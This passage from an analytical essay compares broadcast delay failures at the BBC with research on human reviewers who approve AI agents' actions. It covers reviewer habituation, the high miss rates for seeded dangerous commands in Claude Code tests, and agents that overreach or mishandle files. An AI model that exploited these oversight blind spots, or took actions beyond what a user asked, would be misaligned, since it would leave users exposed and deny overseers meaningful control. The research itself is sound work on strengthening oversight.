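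The staff could also have asked the editorial policy team in Salford or the BBC's lawyers for help. Complete Music Update points out that the chanting would presumably have ended before anyone had finished consulting them. Advice by phone is much less useful when the stream has no delay, but the staff could still have cut it late and spared viewers the rest of the set.

Davie told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that staff "read it as harm and offence", put up warnings, and did not pull the stream. In a statement after the set, the BBC described the warning as "in line with our editorial guidelines" but accepted that, with hindsight, the team should have pulled the stream (LBC, 2025). The staff seem to have followed their plan for offensive material without having been told clearly enough when a warning would no longer be adequate.

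If so, a delay alone might not have helped. The team had time to reconsider between the first and second warnings, and it still decided to continue. With a 30-second delay, the same people applying the same rule could easily have reached the same decision.

Davie, the most senior person at the BBC, learned what had happened at about 5 p.m., after the set had ended, and told staff to keep the performance off the on-demand service. They did, but the live feed from that stage, by then showing other acts, stayed up until shortly after 8 p.m. while staff worked on a technical solution. Viewers could presumably rewind the feed to the earlier set, so the performance was probably still available for about three hours after Davie's order.

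### What the complaints unit made of it

The Executive Complaints Unit examined four complaints about the set and partly upheld them. BBC News' *BBC partly upholds complaints over Bob Vylan set* sets out the reasoning:

- On harm and offence, the unit found a breach. It considered the chants about the IDF, the slogans "From the river to the sea" and "Free, free Palestine", and the abuse of the record company boss. "Taken in the round", it decided, the comments could fairly be described as antisemitic.
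- On incitement to crime, it found no breach. It called the IDF chant "clearly more problematic" than the slogans, but reasoned that the target was an institution, and one that ethnicity or religion does not define.
- On impartiality, it found no breach, because a music festival does not have to meet the same standard as news.

Davie's explanation was that staff had misread a plainly antisemitic broadcast as a matter of "harm and offence", but that was the only heading under which the unit found a breach. The staff had arguably picked the right rule but wrongly thought that a warning was enough to comply with it.

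The phrase "taken in the round" also suggests why the mistake was easy to make. Someone monitoring a stream hears one remark at a time and may decide each time that it deserves only a warning, whereas the unit could consider all the remarks together. If a second warning had automatically ended the stream or sent the decision to someone more senior, it would have been harder for the team to keep treating each remark separately.

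By 23 July, Ofcom had received 257 complaints about the set, plus 13 about Bob Vylan and other artists together (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2025). These numbers are a poor guide to how many people complained overall, since viewers normally have to complain to the BBC first. Ofcom did not reopen the matter. The BBC had already upheld one complaint about the festival coverage at least in part, and Ofcom closed it in early 2026 because it saw no substantive issue that needed further consideration (Ofcom, 2026).

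The BBC had by then changed its rules. In July 2025 it announced that it would no longer broadcast or stream high-risk music performances live, that festival teams would always have an editorial policy adviser on site, and that staff would get "more detailed, practical guidance on the threshold for withdrawing a live stream". By September, Davie was telling MPs that the first change meant putting high-risk acts on a delay. He also planned to train all staff to recognise antisemitism and Islamophobia.

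The guidance on thresholds most directly addresses what went wrong. An adviser on site should also help, because talking in the same room takes less time than calling Salford. The ban on live coverage is the easiest new rule to check from outside the BBC, but it depends on the risk assessment. If the BBC puts an act in too low a category, the act will still go out live.

A few senior staff stepped back from their day-to-day work on music and live events. Davie called the people involved well-intentioned and told MPs in September that the disciplinary process was still going on.

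### Two hours to find one word

The BAFTAs took place at the Royal Festival Hall in London on 22 February 2026, and BBC One showed an edited version of the ceremony about two hours later. John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette syndrome, attended because of *I Swear*, a film about his life. Tourette syndrome causes involuntary movements and sounds known as tics, and Davidson's can include offensive words.

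The organisers knew this might happen. Screen Daily (2026) lists the precautions that Davie described afterwards: someone would brief the audience; the host, Alan Cumming, would have lines ready to read from the stage; and the edit team would bleep or cut the strongest language.

Davidson shouted a racial slur about 14 minutes and 45 seconds into the programme as broadcast, while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting the visual effects award. The slur was indistinct, and nobody in the editing truck heard it. About ten minutes later, he shouted the same word as Wunmi Mosaku accepted the best supporting actress award. This time the team heard it and cut it out.

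It isn't clear why the team heard one and missed the other. The sound was loud enough for a microphone to pick up, and Davidson later asked why the organisers had seated him near one. The team also had to shorten the ceremony to fit its slot, which involved trimming speeches, including one by the director Akinola Davies Jr.

The BBC may also have been more worried about other risks. Two days before the ceremony, Dawn's *BBC on alert for political messages, swearing during upcoming BAFTA Awards* (2026) repeated a report that executives feared political statements and swearing, and quoted a source as saying "They can't have another Glastonbury". The team still had a plan for Davidson's tics, and it caught the second slur by following that plan.

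The two-hour delay let the team remove anything it had noticed, but it could catch a word everyone had missed only if somebody listened to the recording again. Someone who had not been at the ceremony could have watched the finished programme before it aired, listening only for offensive language. The BBC has not published a full account of who checked the finished version, so someone may have done this and also missed the slur. If nobody did, the team listened for the word only once, despite having a delay about 1,400 times as long as NBC's at the 2012 Super Bowl.

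### The report of the wrong slur

The team had another chance to remove the second slur when people reported it soon after it was shouted. According to *Letter from Tim Davie CBE, Director General, BBC* (2026), which Parliament published on 6 March, people including BAFTA staff told the team in the truck that someone had shouted a racial slur. The team had just removed a different one and, in Davie's words, "mistakenly believed they had edited out the incident that was being referenced" (TheWrap, *BBC Director General Explains How ‘Sinners’ Slur Made It Into BAFTAs Broadcast*, 2026).

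| | First slur | Second slur |
|---|---|---|
| On stage | Jordan and Lindo, presenting an award | Mosaku, accepting an award |
| Did the truck hear it? | No | Yes |
| What the team did | Nothing | Cut it from the programme |
| How the team understood the reports | Did not know there was a first slur | Thought the reports were about this one |
| Did it air? | Yes | No |

A detection failure occurs when the reviewer misses the violation, as with the first slur. Glastonbury was a decision failure, because staff noticed the chanting but made the wrong choice about it. The next failure, in the truck, was a matching failure, because the team connected a true report to the wrong event.

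Good work can cause matching failures. If the team had missed both slurs, they would probably have searched the recording when one was reported. Because they had caught the second, the report seemed to be about the slur they had already dealt with.

Most obvious descriptions would have fit both events, which involved the same word, the same speaker and the same film (Jordan, Lindo and Mosaku all appeared in *Sinners*). To distinguish them, the person reporting the slur needed to say who was on stage or which award it was, or somebody in the truck needed to ask.

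The message may also have lost detail. The Anglo-Celt's *Film studio raised immediate concerns about racial slur at Baftas* reports that representatives of Warner Bros, the studio behind *Sinners*, raised the matter at once and were assured that their request would be passed on. Such a request had to go from the studio to BAFTA and then to the truck. After two conversations, "There was a slur when Michael B. Jordan was on stage" can easily become "there was a slur", though there is no public record of the words anyone used.

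The team had enough time to check. The first slur was spoken about two hours before it aired, and the reports started a little over ten minutes after it was spoken, which left roughly an hour and three-quarters. The programme up to the second slur lasted about 25 minutes, so one person could have listened to all of it three or four times.

A made-up example shows how much it matters to match each report to the right moment in the recording. Suppose an edit team hears nine in ten slurs, and somebody reports nine in ten of those it misses. If the team traces every report correctly, only one slur in 100 gets to air. If it wrongly dismisses half of the reports, 5.5 in 100 do, even though the team and the public catch slurs at the same rates as before.

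This is easy to fix. A team can log each cut with its time and the name of whoever was on stage, and close a report only when both match an entry. Matching is easier still with written messages, because software can number each message and people can cite that number when they complain.

### Overnight on iPlayer

After the programme aired, people complained on social media and elsewhere about the slur. The BBC left the recording on iPlayer. According to Davie, the on-site team did not believe the word was audible.

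This was a different mistake from the one before the broadcast, when the team thought it had removed the word. Now there was a specific claim about what viewers could hear, and anyone at the BBC could have tested it by playing the passage. Kate Phillips, the chief content officer, later acknowledged "a lack of clarity among the team" over whether the word was audible on the recording. Staff close to the event may have been the wrong people to decide whether it was audible, since they already believed the edit had worked.

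The BBC reviewed its decision after further discussion overnight, and the question reached Phillips on Monday morning. She wrote in a memo to staff, which appears in TheWrap's *BAFTAs Broadcast Cut 2nd Racial Slur Before Including the Other ‘In Error’*, that she asked for the programme to be removed when she learned that the slur was audible.

The complaints unit says the decision to remove it was made at about 9.30 a.m., but Davie wrote in his letter that it was removed at 11.47 a.m. If both times are right, the BBC took more than two hours to carry out the decision. That would be similar to the three hours at Glastonbury, and would suggest that the BBC was slow to take things down even when a senior person had told it to. But the unit's time could be that of an earlier step, such as an agreement to refer the matter upwards.

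Complaints to the regulator would not have raised the alarm sooner. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) on the BAFTAs shows two complaints on the night of the broadcast and 80 the next day. The total was 129 by 2 March, and Ofcom closed them all because the complainants had not yet gone through the BBC's own complaints process.

In April the complaints unit ruled that the broadcast had breached the BBC's standards on harm and offence. It found that the slur was "highly offensive" and had "no editorial justification", but that the breach was unintentional. TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* (2026) quotes the unit's view that leaving the recording up for so long "aggravated the offence". STV News' *BBC breached editorial standards over BAFTAs racial slur* counts the late takedown as a separate breach, alongside the broadcast and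 the failure to edit it.

BAFTA commissioned a separate review of its own part from a consultancy, RISE Associates. According to the conclusion BAFTA (2026) published, the organisation had not fully appreciated the risk, staff had not escalated early warning signs, and there was no "clear operational command structure" on the night. The lack of a clear command structure may help to explain the matching failure, because a report is more likely to get lost if nobody is responsible for following it until someone has checked the recording.

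### Did the BBC learn from Glastonbury?

Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee, wrote to Davie a few days after the BAFTAs and raised questions about "the extent to which lessons have been learned", as quoted in V2 Radio's *BBC investigating 'serious mistake' after racial slur shouted during BAFTAs broadcast*.

The BBC could have followed all its 2025 rules and still broadcast the slur. The ceremony was not broadcast live, so the ban on live coverage of risky music acts would have made no difference even if it had applied to awards shows. A clearer threshold for cutting would not have helped, because nobody doubted that the word had to be cut. The 2025 rules would have helped most if the team had heard the slur and hesitated to cut it.

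The remedies after the BAFTAs more closely match what went wrong there. Screen Daily (2026) reported in April that Phillips had promised to assess risks better before major live events, with agreed ways to escalate a problem. The BBC would also review its set-up at such events to ensure "effective, real-time monitoring of what goes to air", and remind teams how and when to remove a programme from iPlayer. The complaints unit's finding also mentions final checks before major events and monitoring of social media.

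Monitoring the output gives the BBC a second chance to detect a word, preferably through someone who was not working in the truck that evening. Monitoring social media should bring in reports sooner, but at the BAFTAs the reports arrived before the broadcast. More reports would help only if somebody compared each one with the recording. None of the published remedies clearly requires this comparison, although a good escalation procedure might include it.

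There is little evidence so far of how well the changes work. Glastonbury had a planned fallow year in 2026, so the rule on high-risk acts has not had its most obvious test. When Davie's successor, Matt Brittin, appeared before the committee in July, Huq asked how he would avoid having to apologise for mistakes all the time. He said that the BBC should own a mistake, apologise at once and then find out what had gone wrong. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) also records that he had appointed a deputy, Rhodri Talfan Davies, partly to make sure that someone takes charge of problems immediately. Brittin's answer included no results from the new checks.

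The prank on *Strictly Come Dancing* in November 2026 partly tested whether the BBC's response had improved since the BAFTAs. The BBC responded better this time, with an on-air apology and an edited iPlayer version. But the problem was also much easier, because nobody at the BBC had to work out whether the noises were audible or which incident the complaints were about.

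## How often do human reviewers miss what they should stop?

Broadcasters publish almost no figures for how often their delay operators miss something. The failures that became public aren't enough to calculate a miss rate, which is the share of all violations that got past the reviewer, because nobody counted the total. A station that cut 90 remarks last year may have missed ten others or several hundred, and its records wouldn't show which.

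In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) shows that if V items arrive, a proportion p of them contain an error, and reviewers detect a proportion d of the errors, then they catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). The institution sees only the errors it catches, so a manager who judges the team by its catches can overlook a rise in misses. Suppose 10,000 items arrive, one in 1,000 contains an error, and the reviewers detect 80% of the errors. They catch eight and miss two. If the volume then doubles and the reviewers, now rushed, detect only 40%, they still catch eight but miss 12.

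Complaint totals include some of the misses, but publicity heavily affects which ones. Most of the early complaints to Ofcom about the BAFTAs came the day after the broadcast, after the slur had become news. Viewers also complain about speech that breaks no rule, so a rise in complaints could result from worse screening, a larger audience or a more famous guest.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers plant the targets and know how many there are. The experiments closest to pre-air review tested people watching a dial, searching simulated luggage or approving an AI agent's actions, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to live speech.

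### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test that imitated the job.

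In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test in which a pointer moved the same distance every second around a blank white face. The participant had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its 1,200 movements.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter, reports that in a two-hour session, people's accuracy in detecting signals fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored it fully. In one version, participants were also waiting for a telephone call, in which they were urged after an hour to try harder. They did worse than the others overall, presumably because the phone distracted them, but improved sharply after the call. Warning people that more signals were likely at a certain time had no effect.

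Many later studies found the same decline, which is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. If delay operators are similar, an operator on a four-hour breakfast show works about the last three and a half hours at the lower level unless somebody takes over. The chapter also reports that lack of sleep worsens the decline, particularly in the early morning, when breakfast radio starts.

Live speech differs from Mackworth's clock in ways that mostly favour the operator. People generally perform better and more steadily when listening than when watching. However, *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that Mackworth found a decline with sounds too. Speech is also more interesting than a pointer, which should keep operators awake, but an interesting programme can distract them from the job, as probably happened at Fox News during the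 car chase.

Practice may also matter. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which people trained over several hundred trials until they could spot a target almost automatically. Their performance then held steady for the whole session, and only tasks that needed deliberate effort showed a decline. Most adults recognise a common swear word automatically, so an operator may catch those reliably for hours. Noticing a libel, or that a series of remarks has become antisemitic, takes effort.

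Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how sure the person has to be before reporting one. Some early experiments found that observers stayed just as sensitive but became more reluctant to report targets, while others found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop paying attention altogether for short periods.

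For a broadcaster these would be different problems. An operator whose criterion has shifted still hears a doubtful word in the third hour, as he would have in the first, but now he lets it go. Clearer sound would not help him much, but he might do better if his boss didn't complain about unnecessary dumps.

### Violations that almost never come

In Mackworth's test the target was gone in a second, much as a spoken word is for a delay operator. Pre-clearance is more like reading an X-ray. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and airport screeners study an image that stays in front of them until they choose to move on. A person approving an AI agent's message can usually do the same.

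People still miss targets under those conditions if the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so experience does not remove it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

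The steepest drop comes from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items of kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so a player could find illegal items fairly often and still miss the rare kinds. Similarly, a moderator who regularly catches swearing might miss a rare kind of violation, such as a home address.

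People may miss rare targets for several reasons. According to the usual account, as Cox (2026) summarises it in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. Some get into the habit of pressing "absent" before they have finished looking. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers disengage more often when there is little to find.

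It is unclear how much of this applies to short messages, since finding a violation in two sentences doesn't require searching a crowded picture. Reviewers of speech also often have to decide whether something is a violation at all, which isn't in question when a baggage screener finds a gun. In such judgements, rarity can have the opposite effect and lead people to flag too much. Cox contrasts missed targets with "concept change", in which people who see few real cases begin to count milder ones. A bored moderator could plausibly make both errors, approving a slur without reading it and later blocking a harmless joke.

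### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers have approved AI output in large numbers for longer than almost anyone else, and they leave public records. On the site GitHub, an AI agent can propose a change to a program, and a person then approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these proposals, 11,429 reviews in total, over seven months in 2025.

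The reviewers became more lenient with experience. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also left fewer comments on particular lines, with the average falling 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, 52% of the reviewers had become more approving, 28% had become less approving, and the rest had not changed.

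Yu and colleagues found that the median number of changed lines per submission stayed flat, which is some evidence that the agents weren't submitting easier work by the end. When they separated the effects of experience and date, a reviewer's own experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. This counts against a general improvement in the agents over the year.

The study also compared agents' code with code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025 the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human code. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1% and the agents' rate was about ten points above it, so the reviewers had not become more generous to everybody.

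These checks help, but size is a crude measure of difficulty, and it doesn't show whether a better model wrote better code. The human comparison is also weaker if programmers were giving agents more of their routine work during those months. The code they still wrote themselves would then have been harder on average, and reviewers would have approved less of it without changing their standards.

Yu and colleagues treat the fall in comments as a sign that people were looking less carefully. But reviewers mostly comment on what they want changed, so comments could also have fallen because reviewers approved more submissions. If the code had improved, approvals would have risen and comments would have fallen too. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time in the queue, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

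The study did not test whether the approved code worked, so it cannot show how many errors reviewers missed. A reviewer who began by rejecting good code and then learned to trust it would produce the same figures as one who had stopped reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their evidence for habituation suggestive, which seems about right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives some independent reason to take habituation seriously. It brings together research on automation in which people who supervised a mostly reliable system became worse at noticing when it went wrong.

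### One dangerous command

The AI company Anthropic has directly measured how often users miss a dangerous command. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user's permission before running a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, as in a seeded test, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

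Testers did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Habituation is the natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted, and real users might well be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a figure that made people look bad, since it was announcing an automated check to replace them. Even so, the true miss rate could be well below the reported 86% and still not be reassuring.

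The same announcement says that users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure means much less, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that steady approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than trust. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative. People evidently do read something that resembles a decision, and plans come up far less often than commands.

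Two smaller experiments with everyday tasks found lower miss rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant during an imaginary day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved 96 of the 238 requests for these actions (40.3%). They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

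The rate varied widely with the action. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably forgive. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, the closest thing in these studies to an AI speaking to an audience without permission. Another group in the experiment wrote standing rules first and could choose "ask me" for any kind of action. When the assistant then asked them about the public post, 15 of 31 approved it.

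Reviewers can also miss an unsafe request because they can't see the context that makes it unsafe. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an assistant that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the assistant built the file from data the user had said must not leave the company. In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests.

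Participants who saw a plain prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who could see the user's original instructions and a log of the assistant's earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts arranged around the likely consequence approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups may be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. The group that approved the fewest unsafe requests also refused more of the safe ones than the plain-prompt group did, 14.2% compared with 8.3%, and their typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

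A live chat moderator could easily have the same problem. "Yes, exactly" is harmless unless the agent is replying to a slur, and a moderator whose approval window shows only the draft wouldn't see the slur.

Some users avoid reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, automatic approval was on for the agent's actions. Some users had turned it on because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

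### Ten violations in 10,000 messages

A hypothetical AI agent writes 10,000 public messages a day, ten of which are violations. A reviewer reads every message before it goes out, misses 10% of the violations and wrongly stops 2% of the acceptable messages. Each day, the reviewer catches nine violations and lets one through, but also blocks about 200 of the 9,990 acceptable messages.

The reviewer therefore stops about 209 messages a day and is right about nine of them, or 4%. Because violations are so rare, this would be true of any reviewer with these error rates, however conscientious. A manager who looks through the blocked messages will find that almost all of them were fine, and will probably push the reviewer in the wrong direction by telling them to be less strict.

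The error rates are generous, too. Here is the same day with the rates from the two smaller experiments:

| Reviewer | Misses | Wrongly stops | Violations that go out (of 10) | Good messages blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 2% | 1 | 200 |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 40.3% | 5.9% | 4 | 590 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 55% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 830 |
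| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 24.2% | 14.2% | 2.4 | 1,420 |

The people in those experiments weren't reviewing public messages, and at least a third of the requests they saw were bad. If only one message in 1,000 were a violation, people would presumably become less suspicious, so they would block fewer good messages and miss more violations. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, would have let through between eight and nine of the ten violations.

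Review also takes time. With the best display, it took 33 seconds a message, so reviewing 10,000 messages a day would take about 92 hours, or 13 people working seven-hour shifts without a break. At Yan's eight seconds a message, it would take about 22 hours, which a team of three or four could manage in theory.

A reviewer can miss fewer violations by being stricter, but will also block more acceptable messages, and signal detection theory gives an estimate of how many. In its simplest version, each message seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and the reviewer stops everything above a chosen threshold. The degree of wrongness follows two bell curves of equal width, one for acceptable messages and one for violations. The example's error rates put the centres of the curves 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the reviewer lowers the threshold until only 1% of violations get through, about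 16% of acceptable messages are blocked too. The reviewer would then block roughly 1,560 acceptable messages a day to stop one more violation on most days.

### When does a second reviewer help?

Adding a second reviewer seems better than making one reviewer stricter. Two people with the example's error rates could read every message, with each message sent only if both approve. As with a second delay operator, misses would fall from 10% to 1% if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, so one violation would get through every ten days instead of every day. Together, they would block about 400 good messages a day, far fewer than the 1,560 that one strict reviewer would block.

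This depends on how many of the violations missed by the first reviewer the second one catches. If he catches half, 5% of violations go out, or one every two days. If he catches none, his only effect is to block another 200 or so messages.

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same violations, because some are harder to spot. Suppose 80% of violations are obvious and each reviewer misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are subtle and each reviewer misses 40%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall. But both miss 0.06% of the obvious violations and 16% of the subtle ones. That is 3.25% of all violations, nearly all of them subtle, compared with 1% if the reviewers' misses were independent.

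Sharing equipment or a standard has the same effect. Extra people in the BAFTA truck, for instance, would have heard the same indistinct sound.

A second look works best against simple lapses. When searching for a letter T among Ls, people reliably miss 5% to 10% of targets in plain view. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites earlier work in which those errors were largely random, so someone who missed a target once was not especially likely to miss it in the same display again. Working side by side may remove this advantage. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and having two people search together did not help. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and it also produced more false alarms.

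Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much human review adds to an automated check. The automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and allowed 116. People caught only six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the machine also blocked. If human and machine errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the machine missed were also harder for people to catch. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the machine alone.

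To save money, many organisations would show the second reviewer only the messages the first had approved. In the example, that means 9,791 messages, only one of which contains a violation. Violations would be ten times rarer than they were for the first reviewer, and a colleague would have called every message safe, so the second reviewer would very likely miss more than 10% of violations.

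## What acceptable speech does screening remove?

A second reviewer catches more violations but also adds false stops, and figures for broadcasters' false stops are even scarcer than those for their misses. Viewers complain about swear words they hear, but can't easily do so about a harmless sentence they never heard.

### A few seconds at a time

Screening removes some acceptable speech because of the equipment, since a full dump deletes harmless speech along with the offending word. Operators also sometimes mistime the cut. In 2002, Fox's operator missed Cher's swear word and cut what she said next.

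Operators also cut speech that they wrongly suspect contains swearing. *Joint Comments* (2006), filed with the FCC by Fox Television Stations, CBS, NBC Universal and NBC Telemundo, describes a delayed broadcast of a music performance in which a "vigilant" standards employee removed part of a song for fear that it contained an expletive. A later review found none. The example helped the networks argue against the FCC's policy, but it is easy to believe, since sung words are hard to make out and the employee probably had only a few seconds to decide.

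The FCC replied to this argument in its 2006 order on the Billboard awards. It accepted that an "over-zealous" employee might dump lawful material, but decided that preventing broadcasts like Nicole Richie's mattered more. It also quoted an appeals court's view that some self-censorship is "inevitable and not necessarily undesirable" if there are proper standards. The FCC did not estimate how often operators remove lawful speech, which matters because losing one verse a year seems reasonable but losing one in every show might not be.

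Editors with two hours can cut more precisely, but they also have time to remove speech for other reasons. At the BAFTAs in February 2026, the director Akinola Davies Jr won the award for outstanding debut with *My Father's Shadow* and said "free Palestine" in his speech. The BBC cut those words from its edited programme, and some people called the cut censorship. The team had missed a racial slur in the same programme, which probably made the criticism worse.

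RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reports that the BBC's complaints unit decided that cutting Davies's remarks did not breach the BBC's standards. The unit found that Davies was entitled to express his views, but the team had to fit a ceremony of about three hours into a two-hour slot. It also found that the content of the remarks played no part in the team's decision to cut them, except that the team considered them outside the main focus of the event.

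That is a large exception, because deciding that a remark is off the subject requires judging its content. An editor who must cut a third of a film ceremony and keeps the parts about film will remove most of the political remarks without objecting to any of them. Viewers would see the same programme if the editor had made those cuts to avoid trouble. The BBC also had a motive to avoid trouble, since the press had reported before the ceremony that its executives feared political statements.

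The unit may well have been right. Two words take about a second to say, so saving time better explains the cut if the team removed a longer passage around them. A log made during the edit, with the length of each cut and the reason for it, would be stronger evidence than the editors' later memories. It would also show whether the team cut other digressions, such as jokes and thanks to relatives, at a similar rate.

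### Sixty-six stations and one film

The best-documented false stop in American television removed an entire film. ABC planned to show *Saving Private Ryan*, about American soldiers in the Second World War, on Veterans Day, 11 November 2004. It had shown the film uncut in 2001 and 2002. According to RBR's *FCC stays out of Ryan dispute, so will PTC*, the FCC said it had received one complaint about the swearing and had denied it. But in March 2004 the FCC had announced that a single swear word could be indecent, and the soldiers in the film swear many times.

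Sixty-six of ABC's 225 affiliates refused to show *Saving Private Ryan*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Some stations pass on “Private Ryan” over indecency concerns* (2004) reports that the station owner Hearst-Argyle asked to start the film at 10 p.m., when the indecency ban lifts. ABC refused. The network couldn't offer a milder version either, because its contract with the studio prohibited editing, according to TV Technology's *Dozens of ABC affiliates silence “Private Ryan”*. The FCC would not rule in advance on whether the film was indecent, probably because it did not want to look like a government censor.

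Ray Cole, whose company owned ABC stations in Iowa and Nebraska, wondered whether they could show a film with a mature rating before 10 p.m. "With the current FCC, we just don't know," he said, TVWeek reported. His station had already shown the film twice in prime time without complaint.

One station removed less speech. Deseret News' *TV stations cancel "Saving Private Ryan"* (2004) reports that KTVX in Salt Lake City showed the film with a few audio edits of its own, to cut "only the most intense language". It is unclear how this fitted with the studio's contract.

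In *Commission Denies Indecency Complaints Against Veterans Day Broadcast of “Saving Private Ryan”* (2005), the FCC decided that the film's language was neither indecent nor profane in context. The decision came three and a half months after the broadcast, too late for the stations that had refused the film to show it safely on Veterans Day.

The refusing stations reached 36% of American households with a television, according to TVWeek's *FCC Rejects ‘Saving Private Ryan’ Complaints* (2005). They were only 29% of ABC's affiliates, so they were larger than average. This doesn't fit well with the broadcasters' claim that the FCC's policy mainly silenced small stations. The owners RBR named include Hearst-Argyle, Cox, Tribune and Sinclair, all of which could afford lawyers.

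In its brief supporting Fox, the National Association of Broadcasters (2008) gives other examples of what it calls self-censorship:

- Some stations refused or postponed an award-winning documentary about the 11 September attacks.
- More than 80% of the affiliates of PBS, the public television network, chose a censored version of a documentary about the Iraq war.
- Several stations censored or delayed Ken Burns's series *The War* because of four swear words in 14 hours.
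- Stations in Phoenix cut away from the funeral of Pat Tillman, a football player killed while serving in Afghanistan, when his brother swore.
- In 2006 a Vermont public radio station kept a candidate for the state legislature out of a debate because he had previously used a swear word about two students.

The association was trying to win a case, and it calls its evidence "necessarily anecdotal". It is also hard to tell which of these cases were false stops. In 2006 the FCC proposed a $15,000 fine against a college station for a documentary in which blues musicians and record producers swore, so a PBS station that bleeped soldiers may have judged the risk correctly. The Vermont case is more clearly a false stop, because one word the candidate had used elsewhere led the station to exclude everything he might have said.

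The government answered briefly, in a footnote in the Department of Justice's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, that the record "does not bear that out" and that any self-censorship of the two main swear words would be of little constitutional concern. The first point is weak because the figure of 66 stations comes from the FCC itself.

The FCC made a better argument in its 2006 order when it pointed out that NBC, ABC and CBS all said they generally kept the same two words off the air even after 10 p.m., when the law allowed them. Fear of the regulator therefore can't explain all the lawful speech that broadcasters remove. They presumably remove some of it to please viewers and advertisers. But the FCC then cited this practice as evidence that the words violated community standards. If stations become more cautious because they fear a ruling, and the regulator treats their caution as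 evidence of public taste, the standard can become stricter even if public taste hasn't changed.

Cost can also keep harmless programmes off the air. Fox estimated in 2006 that two operators for the live local output of its 35 stations would cost about $16 million a year, or $457,000 a station. The networks' filing gives the typical pre-tax profit of a station in the smallest markets as about $225,000. Such a station would probably need less staffing than one of Fox's, but dropping a live event could still be cheaper than screening it. The broadcasters' brief says that many stations were worried about carrying live school and college sport, or had decided against it.

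The BBC's ban on live coverage of high-risk music acts, announced after Glastonbury in 2025, is milder. The BBC can record a set, check it and show it later, so the audience mainly loses the chance to watch it live. When the BBC did this with Kneecap, it put the set online largely unedited, so it seems to have found little that needed removing.

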